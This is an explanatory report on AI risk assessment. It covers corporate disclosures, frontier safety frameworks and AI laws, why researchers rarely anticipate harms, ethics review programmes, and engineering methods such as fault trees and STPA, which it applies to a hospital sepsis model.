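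References in the body of a patent are more like those in an academic paper than front-page citations are, because inventors use them to explain the background and the method. The two kinds overlap little: only 24% of front-page citations to articles also appear in the text, and 31% of those in the text appear on the front page. Bryan and colleagues tested which kind better reflects what inventors used by studying 171 biotechnology patents that each had a matching scientific paper. Of the roughly 30 references in each paper, an average of 6.9 appeared in the patent's text and 4.1 on its front page.

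Ahmed and colleagues used Marx and Fuegi's dataset *Reliance on Science in Patenting*, which includes citations from both the front pages and the body text of patents, so their count is more complete than one based on front pages alone. But it still omits uses of research that don't involve a patent, such as when a company runs a published bias test before every release or cancels a product because of the result.

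Research on responsible AI can also take years to appear in patents. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, identified 1,747 responsible-AI papers from 2015 to 2022, about 1% of the papers they searched. They found that such work takes about a year to reach public code repositories but up to eight years to reach patents. Most of this research was still recent when Ahmed's data ended. It can also influence companies through regulation. Septiandri and colleagues note that the draft of the EU's AI Act referred to model cards, short documents that researchers proposed for describing a model's intended uses and limits.

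The patent figures do show that responsible-AI research seldom becomes part of a patented invention. As evidence that companies ignore it, they are weak.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to describe their material risks in an annual filing, usually a Form 10-K. According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in filings available by August 15, 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The number of health care companies that did so rose from 5 to 47, and the number of financial companies rose from 14 to 63.

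These are mainly risks to the company itself. The most common was damage to its reputation, which 38% of the companies mentioned. Forty-two companies linked this risk to consumer-facing AI that might make errors or reply inappropriately. Such errors could also hurt consumers, but the companies describe them as a risk to the brand. Forty-one companies mentioned changing regulation, and 40 mentioned cyberattacks that AI makes worse. These are risks to an organization's objectives, as in the general ISO standards, and they overlap only partly with harm to people.

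For *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), the nonprofit Partnership on AI read the financial, sustainability and AI reports of 25 large technology companies and 25 large companies in other industries. 84% of the companies covered the risk of breaking laws or regulations, 80% covered security breaches and system failures, and 64% covered fairness or bias. Far fewer wrote about effects on workers (32%), harm to the environment (30%) or the risks and opportunities that arise when customers use the AI (30%). Only 10% described concerns that outsiders had raised.

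These percentages include any company that mentioned a subject, however briefly. Partnership on AI observes that companies often listed bias, privacy and accuracy as risks without giving their severity, likelihood or any trend. When writing about effects on people and society, companies almost entirely described principles, policies and programs, and gave hardly any numbers. Some companies noted in their reports that they had published test results for their models but did not say what the results were. Investors get only the first of Kaplan and Garrick's three parts of a risk analysis, a list of things that could happen.

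Partnership on AI accepts that not every company needs to cover every subject, and warns that immaterial disclosures can obscure the important ones. A retailer that uses AI to forecast sales, for example, has little to report about national security. But a company that considers bias serious enough to mention presumably has some idea of where it might occur and whom it would affect. Investors would learn more from those details than from another statement of principles.

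### Safety frameworks and model reports

These studies leave out the documents in which frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, discuss risk in most detail. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. Ahmed and colleagues counted peer-reviewed articles, and Partnership on AI looked at corporate reporting. A fair assessment of these companies has to consider their system cards and the related safety policies.

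Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many have since published a policy, or framework, for managing severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, lists twelve developers with a framework, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

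These policies centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model could substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Before release, staff test the model on relevant tasks. If it falls clearly short of the threshold, they can release it with ordinary safeguards. If it reaches the threshold, or they can't rule that out, the policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft of the model.

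A model report presents the results for one model, usually with a description of the tests and of attempts to make the model misbehave. This takes far more work than the typical impact statement in a conference paper, because the developer names a hazard, measures something relevant to it, and states in advance what result would change its decision.

However, the frameworks cover a narrow set of dangers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for a hypothetical developer, is explicitly about potential catastrophic risks. A developer could follow such a policy and never examine whether its chatbot gives worse medical advice in some languages than in others. The developer may examine this elsewhere, since model reports often include tests for bias and accuracy, but the framework's thresholds don't depend on those results.

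Testing a model's capabilities is also only part of assessing its risk. A test can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but not how many people would try to use it for one, how many would succeed or how much damage they would do. Jackson and colleagues argue that assessors need to go beyond isolated measures of capability and trace how harm would occur. They find that work on catastrophic AI risk has produced increasingly sophisticated scenarios but few methods for assigning them probabilities or comparing their importance.

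A developer that measures a danger may not act on it. Google DeepMind researchers tested an early set of models for persuasion, cyberattacks, self-proliferation and the ability to reason about themselves, and rated persuasion the highest risk of the four. Strauss and colleagues criticize later system cards for listing persuasion as a risk without describing safeguards to match.

The biggest omission for applied research is that developers test their own models, and perhaps their own chatbots, but not the thousands of products that other companies build on those models. A school that buys an AI tutor may therefore learn little about it from even an excellent report on the underlying model. Strauss and colleagues point out that when another company connects to a model directly, many of the safeguards in the developer's app may be missing, and that company becomes responsible for adding its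 own. They found little or no published research on how many companies do so, or how well.

### Who has to assess risk by law

Several governments have now written parts of this practice into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares American state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026. The most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law, so the laws mostly stop large developers from abandoning what they already do.

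| Rules | Developers who must assess severe risks | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Due on January 1, 2027 |

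Under the EU's AI Act, developers above the threshold must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Developers of models already on the European market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they are meeting these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

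The Code calls for signatories to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. They make a similar criticism of SB 53 and the Seoul commitments, which call for risk assessment but largely don't specify how to do it. Two developers could therefore both comply even if their assessments differed greatly in quality, and a regulator would have trouble comparing them.

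California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's similar law will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

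Because the American threshold is ten times the European one, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU rules but not the state laws. Most applied AI falls far below both thresholds. A faulty sepsis model could delay treatment for one patient in each of several hundred hospitals and kill more than 50 people in total. The California law still wouldn't apply, because training the model would have taken only a tiny fraction of the threshold computing power and the deaths would be separate incidents.

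### The position of applied research

For most applied work, the more relevant part of the AI Act is its list of high-risk uses, which includes marking students' work, screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Separate provisions cover AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must identify its foreseeable risks, estimate and reduce them, and revise the analysis throughout the system's life as evidence comes in from its use. These duties apply regardless of how much computing power went into the system.

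The EU originally planned to apply most of its requirements for high-risk AI systems from August 2, 2026, but has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as education and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, nor to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A university team can therefore build an essay marker, measure its accuracy on old exam scripts and publish the results without any duty under the Act to assess its risks. If the team tests it on real pupils in a school, it can no longer rely on the second exemption. A company that turns the marker into a product becomes responsible for the assessment.

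Exempting research prototypes from formal assessment is reasonable because most never reach a user, and fully assessing each one would take time and money from work that might make later systems safer. Prototypes are also difficult to assess when nobody knows who will use them or how. But the exemption delays formal analysis until researchers have chosen the data, the task and the measure of success, when those choices are hard to change. Most of the education papers that Gaudeau and colleagues reviewed would be exempt, because no real users had tried the systems they described.

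Commercial systems can fall outside the rules too. The ranking model that Meta's engineers let AI agents rewrite is not a general-purpose model, and ranking search suggestions is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. However, the EU's Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms. A company that builds a product on another company's model usually doesn't take on the frontier developer's duties, although it may have duties of its own if the use is high-risk.

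Organizations that have no legal duty to assess AI risks can use one of two well-known voluntary guides. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, divides the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the system and its setting), measure (evaluate the risks) and manage (act on them). It leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives more specific guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, including when to do the assessment and how to document it. Both guides suit a hospital or a small company as well as a frontier developer.

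## Why researchers seldom look ahead, and what has been tried

The law does not require risk assessments for most research prototypes, so researchers largely decide for themselves whether to think about harm. Much of the direct evidence on why they seldom do comes from two sets of interviews.

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All had built systems in their research, and nine had released one to the public. All 20 said researchers ought to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen some from their own work. Yet none looked for them as a regular part of a project. Ten said they spent too little time considering them, and four said they spent none. They generally did so only when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference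 required it.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers at companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI can do harm, but nearly always thought dealing with it was someone else's job.

Interviews reveal the reasons people give for their behavior, and a researcher is more likely to say "I was too busy" than "I didn't care". Neither set of interviews can show how much each cause contributes. Some other common explanations are supported only by argument.

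### What reviewers reward

Academic careers depend on publications, and reviewers accept papers mainly for their results. Thinking about possible harms takes time away from the work that gets a paper accepted. Several people told Do and colleagues about this pressure, and one associate professor said AI researchers can have a paper written within three months of starting a project. A university researcher told Widder and Nafus that nobody at conferences asks about ethical steps: "Usually they just want to see your result." An engineer at a company said he had no time in his normal week to think about responsible AI, and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

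The 2020 NeurIPS requirement did little to change these incentives, because reviewers could not reject a paper for its impact statement alone. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) argue that if the statement barely affects acceptance, authors facing a deadline will work on the paper instead. The conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, although Liu and colleagues say it gained the power to do so only in 2021. But only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions went to the ethics reviewers.

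A candid statement could even hurt its author. *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that reviewers could flag the work itself as unethical, and that the statement might alert them to the problem. An author who knew of a danger that reviewers would probably miss was therefore slightly safer leaving it out. This incentive follows from the rules, but nobody has counted how many authors left out a danger because of it.

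### Training, and what ethics boards cover

Computer scientists typically have no training in working out the social effects of their research. One new professor told Do and colleagues that he felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Some PhD students assumed that their advisers had already checked for problems, while several professors assumed that students had learned how to check in ethics courses.

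Several interviewees also relied on their university's institutional review board, the committee that protects people who take part in research. But US rules exclude a project's effects on society at large from these boards' review, and many AI projects have no human participants.

Researchers outside computer science have the same problem. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funding body asked nanoscience researchers to list the environmental, health, social and ethical risks of their proposed projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. They later said they had lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

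Researchers clearly feel untrained, but it is less certain whether training would change what they do. One professor said an ethics class had helped a student spot ethical problems that the professor had overlooked, but neither set of interviews systematically compared people with and without such training.

### Harm as someone else's job

Programmers make large systems manageable by dividing them into modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work. Widder and Nafus argue that this also encourages programmers to treat anything beyond their own module, including the module's effects on people, as not part of their job.

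Many AI products pass through a long chain of developers. The software that detects intruders at a power plant, for example, might begin as an academic paper, become a free pretrained model, and reach the plant through a company that adapts it to the plant's cameras. Engineers at every point in such chains passed responsibility to others. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines who can't stop a buyer from using one to make gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, expected the client who eventually deployed the service to deal with bias. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for the defense industry was much closer to the users, but was glad that program managers handled the customers.

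Authors do the same in print. Liu and colleagues found that some left practitioners to deal with harm, usually telling them to take "care" or "caution" with little further guidance. Others left it to future work, or argued that their paper shared the risks of its whole subfield and added none. That last argument can be true of every paper in a field, which leaves nobody responsible for the field's total risk. In 14 of the 96 reviews, ethics reviewers also described a problem as belonging to the wider field, in some cases as a reason not to reject the paper.

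Leaving harm to users makes little sense if they don't know what to look for, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that they may not, because suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality. Some dangers also appear only when parts from different suppliers interact. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) analyzes a database of reported AI incidents, 30.9% of which involved irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance. In about half of those cases the model was also unreliable. Users were evidently not catching everything that developers had left to them.

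Some engineers did act on harms outside their own module. A client asked one team to build software to track garment workers' movements. One engineer watched the client's videos, and Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who did. She saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew.

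### Failures of imagination

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, suggest that people who try to foresee harm often picture too narrow a range of futures. They read 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2020. Some authors wrote as if "harm" meant only war or mass disaster. Others assumed that defending models against attack was good in itself, and didn't consider how that work might go wrong. A technology can also end up being used for something far from its original purpose. Developers first built general sentiment classifiers to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent.

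Boyarskaya and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture and illustrate it with quotations but no counts, though it fits other evidence. Liu and colleagues noticed that authors kept citing the same few misuses, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. A language researcher told Do and colleagues that their team had released a demonstration expecting few people to try it, and the public then tested it with over a million inputs designed to make it fail.

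Good intentions also seem to lead researchers to consider fewer possible harms. One professor said that her research was meant to reduce an existing problem, so it made no sense for her to worry as much about negative consequences.

An author with plenty of imagination but no time can also write a short, conventional impact statement, so readers can't tell from the text alone whether the cause is a lack of imagination or poor incentives.

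### The cost of writing risks down

A company that puts a danger in writing may alarm its customers, and a plaintiff could later use the document to help prove that the company knew about the danger. Prunkl and colleagues argue that employers therefore have reasons to play down some risks, and that this could bias their researchers' impact statements. They offer no data on how often such bias occurs.

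Some evidence supports the commercial side of the argument. An engineer told Widder and Nafus that his company was already losing customers and that he didn't want discussions of ethics to become a bottleneck. But reputation also gives companies a reason to consider ethics. Another company canceled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using the company's software unethically, and several engineers thought that a reputation for responsible AI helped sales.

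The NeurIPS figures for 2020 don't support a strong version of this explanation, since researchers opted out of the impact statement slightly less often for purely industrial papers than for academic ones. The figures don't refute it either, because a cautious employer can be happy with a statement that mentions only familiar and harmless-sounding risks.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a well-trained researcher with plenty of time and no legal worries would face what the technology scholar David Collingridge called the dilemma of control. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. The designers of a sepsis model can easily choose different data or a different kind of alert, but they don't yet know how nurses will respond. By the time they find out, hundreds of hospitals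 may have built their routines around the model.

This argument is about technology in general, and it can easily become an excuse. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *It's Time to Do Something*, reply that researchers already confidently predict the benefits of their work, which are just as uncertain. They also think many harmful uses are predictable, and say the threat self-driving vehicles posed to jobs was obvious years in advance. That example shows that people can identify a hazard early, but estimating its likelihood, size and timing is much harder, and Hecht and colleagues don't claim that researchers could do it.

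Publishing habits make the dilemma worse. Two of the researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed had discovered harmful consequences of their work after publishing it. They wanted to warn others, but they could not revise their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new work. As a result, researchers who build on those papers can't learn from the mistake.

### When leaving it out is reasonable

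Some papers have no foreseeable effect of their own. Adding a paragraph about deepfakes to a proof of how quickly an algorithm converges would help nobody. This reason for not looking ahead is much weaker for applied work. Do and colleagues deliberately chose applied researchers for their study, and many of them still thought their projects were too early or too obscure to cause harm. None could say at what stage a project would need checking.

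Specialists may also do the job better. Prunkl and colleagues remark that nobody would ask an ethicist to write a section on whether a method is computationally feasible. The specialist literature is large. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety, published up to July 2025. But they excluded safety papers about particular applications, such as electricity grids, so their collection can't show how well specialists cover applied systems. Specialists also depend on authors to tell them where a method fails. It makes sense for authors to supply those facts and for specialists to help trace the effects, much as the more thoughtful nanoscience applicants did.

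The most serious objection is that compulsory statements become a formality. Prunkl and colleagues warn that authors may come to see ethics as a box to tick, and may resent it. Readers could also get a false sense of security from a statement that omits the main risk. UK Research and Innovation, the British public research funder, dropped the separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

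Hecht and colleagues expected some boilerplate but thought it would still be better than silence. An empty statement does little damage if everyone ignores it, but a school that mistook it for a real assessment might not do its own. Neither Hecht's group nor Prunkl and colleagues measured how often readers rely on the statements. Prunkl's group suggests improving them rather than abolishing them, through clearer instructions, outside experts and prizes for good ones. They would keep the requirement only if its benefits turned out to outweigh its drawbacks.

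### Changing peer review

Hecht and colleagues first proposed in 2018 that reviewers require papers and grant applications to discuss all reasonable effects on society, good and bad, and to support their claims with evidence. As a starting point, authors would have to address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. Reviewers would not reject a paper for seeming likely to do more harm than good, but universities would consider a researcher's choice of projects when hiring or promoting, as they already do with plagiarism. Funding bodies would be stricter, on the grounds that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for research that will hurt them.

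NeurIPS tried part of this idea with its compulsory statement in 2020, and referred authors to the proposal. The ethics reviews of 2021 went further and gave authors individual advice. Liu and colleagues report that authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and were willing each time to adopt at least some of the suggestions. One team promised to replace a questionable dataset that it had used only because an earlier paper had.

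But the conference checked these promises only when it had made acceptance conditional on the changes. The reviewers also saw each project only after the authors had finished it, and Liu and colleagues had no evidence on whether the advice prevented harm.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A review is more likely to change research if it happens before the research begins. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes such a process at Stanford University, called the Ethics and Society Review. It works with a funding program for AI research, which releases no money until the review is complete.

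Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their project's design follows them. The funding program first selects proposals on scientific merit. At least two professors then read each selected proposal, one from a field close to the project and one with a different perspective, and score their level of concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some at once and asks the other applicants to respond, which can take several rounds. It can recommend against funding as a last resort.

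In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. The organizers then surveyed the leaders of the small projects. Leaders from 23 of the 35 projects replied, and 58% of the respondents said the review had influenced the design of their research. That figure is very uncertain because the sample was small. *Ethics and Society Review*, the published version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through the process again. Bernstein says in Stanford University's *Q&A* that this surprised him, because he had expected complaints about red tape.

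The survey is encouraging but weak evidence. Respondents judged the review's influence on their own work, and nobody had recorded their plans or attitudes beforehand. A few had applied partly because of the review, so those few were probably more interested in ethics than most researchers.

"Influence" could also mean different things. One team planned AI tutors, and the panel worried that the tutors might replace teachers or concentrate on the pupils who were easiest to keep enrolled. The team agreed to design the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room and to test it with diverse groups of pupils, which constrained the product. Another team was developing sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. After two rounds of questions, it promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper, but an employer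 who wanted to misuse the sensors could ignore that explanation.

The review also differs from a full risk assessment in how it treats probability. Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, which the organizers saw as playing it down, so they changed the form to require steps to reduce the risk. This probably led to more useful projects, but Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk includes likelihood, so a well-supported argument that a harm is unlikely is a legitimate part of an assessment. The form doesn't ask applicants to estimate how likely a harm is, so the panel has no numbers for comparing risks across projects.

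Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, told the US National Science Foundation that the process had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and errors by the AI tool in 34%. These figures measure how often people raised a subject, not how often the harm occurs.

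The most promising case concerned an algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic. An example on the review form led the researchers to realize that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then returned to the panel for help, and the panel began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. No one knows whether the form stopped anyone from making a poison, and it would be very hard to find out.

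The program has grown much faster than the evidence for it. The only evaluation Stanford University presents on its page about the review is still the first-year survey. Nobody has published a comparison of reviewed projects with similar ones that skipped the review, or checked whether the reviewed projects later caused less harm.

Companies don't depend on grants, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest they could tie a review to other resources that research teams need, such as permission to hire staff or interns. Since 2013, Microsoft's research division has run an ethics review that looks beyond individual participants.

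### Cards, scenarios and language models

Other remedies are meant to make looking ahead easier. Designers have produced sets of cards, such as the Envisioning Cards and the Tarot Cards of Tech, with prompts about who might use a product and what could go wrong. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers, and none had used any of these tools. The cards are mostly for product designers, and working through them takes a lot of time and effort. Do and colleagues also observe that people have often assumed such tools are effective without testing them much.

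Design fiction is a more elaborate method that involves writing about an imagined future in which people live with the technology, and looking for problems that a list of risks would miss. Researchers have applied it to public data and to their own prototypes, but it is difficult to evaluate because a story can be vivid without describing a danger that matters.

Scenarios may be more informative when the people a system would affect help write or criticize them. Do and colleagues recommend involving these people early, and mention a community panel that another team designed to review research proposals. The supporting evidence comes from a few experiences. One professor's team built something that its users found "deeply offensive", and she later turned to more diverse teams and design methods that involve users. The Stanford panel had only professors in its first year, and its organizers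 called the absence of community members an obvious limitation.

A language model can list a system's possible users, misuses and victims within minutes, which would address the complaint that cards take too long. It might also suggest people whom the authors had not considered. But models learn from existing text, so they may repeat the risks that authors already mention, such as deepfakes and biased datasets.

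The tool could be tested by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of research teams at the start of their projects, then having independent experts compare the designs of both halves at the end. This would be a better test than counting the harms the tool lists, since a model can always produce more of them. It would still measure changes to the systems rather than injuries avoided. Serious harms are rare and can take years to appear, so a trial that counted them directly would need a very large number of systems in use.

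## Risk assessment step by step

Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and chemical companies assess risk in much the same order. For a hospital's sepsis model, the steps look like this:

| Step | What the assessors need | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | The model's version and threshold, the wards, the staff, the period | A written boundary and a list of losses to prevent |
| Find hazards | A diagram of how data, alerts and decisions flow; people who know the ward | A list of ways the system could become dangerous |
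| Analyze causes and consequences | The list of hazards and the existing safeguards | Paths from a cause to an injury |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | Test results, patient records, expert judgment | A probability and a level of harm for each path |
| Compare with a criterion | Those estimates and a limit chosen beforehand | A decision to accept, reduce or refuse each risk |
| Act | The risks above the limit | Changes to the design, staffing or training, and new estimates |
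| Review after release | Incident reports, alert logs, notices of updates | A confirmed or revised assessment |

Most of the techniques for these steps are 50 to 70 years old. Fault trees, for example, are diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. According to Boyer's *NASA Overview of PRA* (2018), Boeing and Bell Labs developed them around 1960 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons. NASA tried them during the Apollo program but abandoned numerical risk estimates because they came out too high.

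The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first large-scale use of such diagrams to estimate how likely a complex system was to fail catastrophically. As the commission's historian recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), its summary gave very low odds of an accident, with more confidence than the limited data justified. Outside reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations indefensible, and the commission disowned the summary. Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's account of how accidents happen proved more useful than its numbers, since it had named two factors in this accident, a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators, as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

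### Setting the scope and finding hazards

A badly chosen scope can exclude the main danger. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, gives the example of assessors who assume that a nuclear plant always has outside power and so never study what happens in a blackout. A hospital would make the same mistake if it assumed that blood-test results always reach its sepsis model promptly, and so never checked what the model does when the laboratory is running three hours late.

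HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is a method the chemical industry developed for finding hazards. People with different jobs meet, divide the system into sections, and combine a list of guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with whatever happens in each section. In a chemical plant, "less" and "flow" make the deviation "reduced flow". For each deviation, the team asks what it would lead to, what could cause it and which safeguards exist, and recommends changes if the safeguards look weak. A study is likely to take several weeks. HAZOP is good at getting people to consider possibilities they would not have raised unprompted.

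A hospital could apply the same guidewords to "alert", which would give deviations such as no alert or more alerts than the nurses can answer. Teams that study software use longer prompts. Engineers studying the digital protection system of a Korean reactor asked what would happen if a sensor reading was wrong but within its normal range, or if an input had the wrong physical units. Both questions also apply to the blood test results that a sepsis model uses.

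Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts instead. The team lists every part, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. An extended version, FMECA, also ranks the failures by priority. FMEA is good at finding single faults in equipment that engineers know well, such as the server that runs the sepsis model or the link that carries test results to it. It's much less useful for the model itself. Teikari notes that the failure modes of software are generally unknown, and a model that learned its rules from patient records is even harder to divide into parts with known faults.

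### Tracing causes and consequences

A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, the "top event", and works back to everything that could cause it. An AND gate in the diagram means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

In Teikari's example, two pumps supply a tank, and either can do so alone. The tank runs short only if both pumps fail, so an AND gate joins them. Any of four faults can stop a pump, so an OR gate joins those. There are then 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of faults that would leave the tank short. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as the smallest combinations of failures that cause the whole system to fail. If each fault has a 1% chance of happening, independently of the others, each pump has about a 3.9% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 0.039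 × 0.039, or about 0.16%. (Teikari's printed answer is 14.8%, apparently from applying the 1% to each pair of faults instead of each single fault.)

For the sepsis model, the top event might be that a patient with sepsis gets antibiotics hours late. This could happen through two failures together, if the model gives no alert and no doctor or nurse notices the illness. It could also happen through a single failure, such as the pharmacy taking hours to send the drug. Fault trees are good at revealing single failures like this, which no other safeguard catches.

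An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts from a first event, such as a patient developing sepsis, and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. The first branch might be whether the model gives an alert, and the next, if it doesn't, whether a nurse notices. Each path ends in an outcome, and the probability of the path is the product of the probabilities along it. Event trees are useful for showing how much each safeguard contributes and what happens after it fails. Assessors often use the two diagrams together. As the Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, fault trees supply the probability that each safety component works, which determines the probabilities at each branch of the event tree.

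### When two safeguards fail together

A small event tree with illustrative figures shows how the arithmetic works for the sepsis model. Suppose 200 patients in a hospital develop sepsis in a year, and everyone who triggers an alert gets treatment. The model misses 8% of the patients, which is 16. Staff fail to catch 25% of those, so 4 patients go untreated.

Now suppose staff come to rely on the model. When it gives no alert, they assume the patient is fine, and they fail to catch 50% of its misses. Eight patients go untreated, twice as many as before. The model's accuracy has not changed, so a test on past patients' records would not detect the increase.

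In symbols, the calculation is:

P(untreated) = P(model misses) × P(staff miss, given that the model misses)

The second factor is easy to get wrong. A hospital may know from old records how often its staff missed sepsis before it bought the model. It can multiply that rate by the model's own miss rate only if the two safeguards are independent, meaning that a failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. They aren't independent if staff rely on the model.

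The assumption can also fail when nobody's behavior changes, because some patients are hard for everyone to diagnose. Suppose that 40 of the 200 have unusual symptoms:

| | Typical symptoms | Unusual symptoms | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Model misses | 4 (2.5%) | 12 (30%) | 16 (8%) |
| Staff would miss without the model | 24 (15%) | 26 (65%) | 50 (25%) |
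| Both miss | 0.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

The overall rates are still 8% and 25%, and multiplying them gives 4 patients. But the model and the staff tend to miss the same patients, so the true figure is about 8.

Engineers call failures that share a cause "common-mode" failures, and the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) devotes an appendix to them. Two backup generators in the same basement offer much less protection than they seem to, because one flood can disable both. To measure the dependence between a sepsis model and the staff, a hospital would have to review patients who had sepsis but never triggered an alert, and count how many the staff caught in time. It would need to repeat the count after a year or two, because the staff's reliance on the model can grow. The count matters more if the model misses many patients. Epic's model missed 40% of cases at the threshold Wong and colleagues used.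 With 200 septic patients, that would be 80 misses, and if the share of those that the staff caught fell from three-quarters to half, the number untreated would rise from 20 to 40.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 without any part failing. According to slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), its software was supposed to shut off the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface.

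FMEA can easily miss an accident like this because it is a search for broken parts. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a team looks for instructions that are dangerous in the circumstances, whether or not anything has failed. Leveson, who helped develop the method, describes four steps in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). The team first lists the losses and hazards it wants to prevent. It then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Next, it looks for unsafe control actions. An instruction can be unsafe because it is missing, unnecessary, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or not long enough. Finally, the team works out why somebody might act that way.

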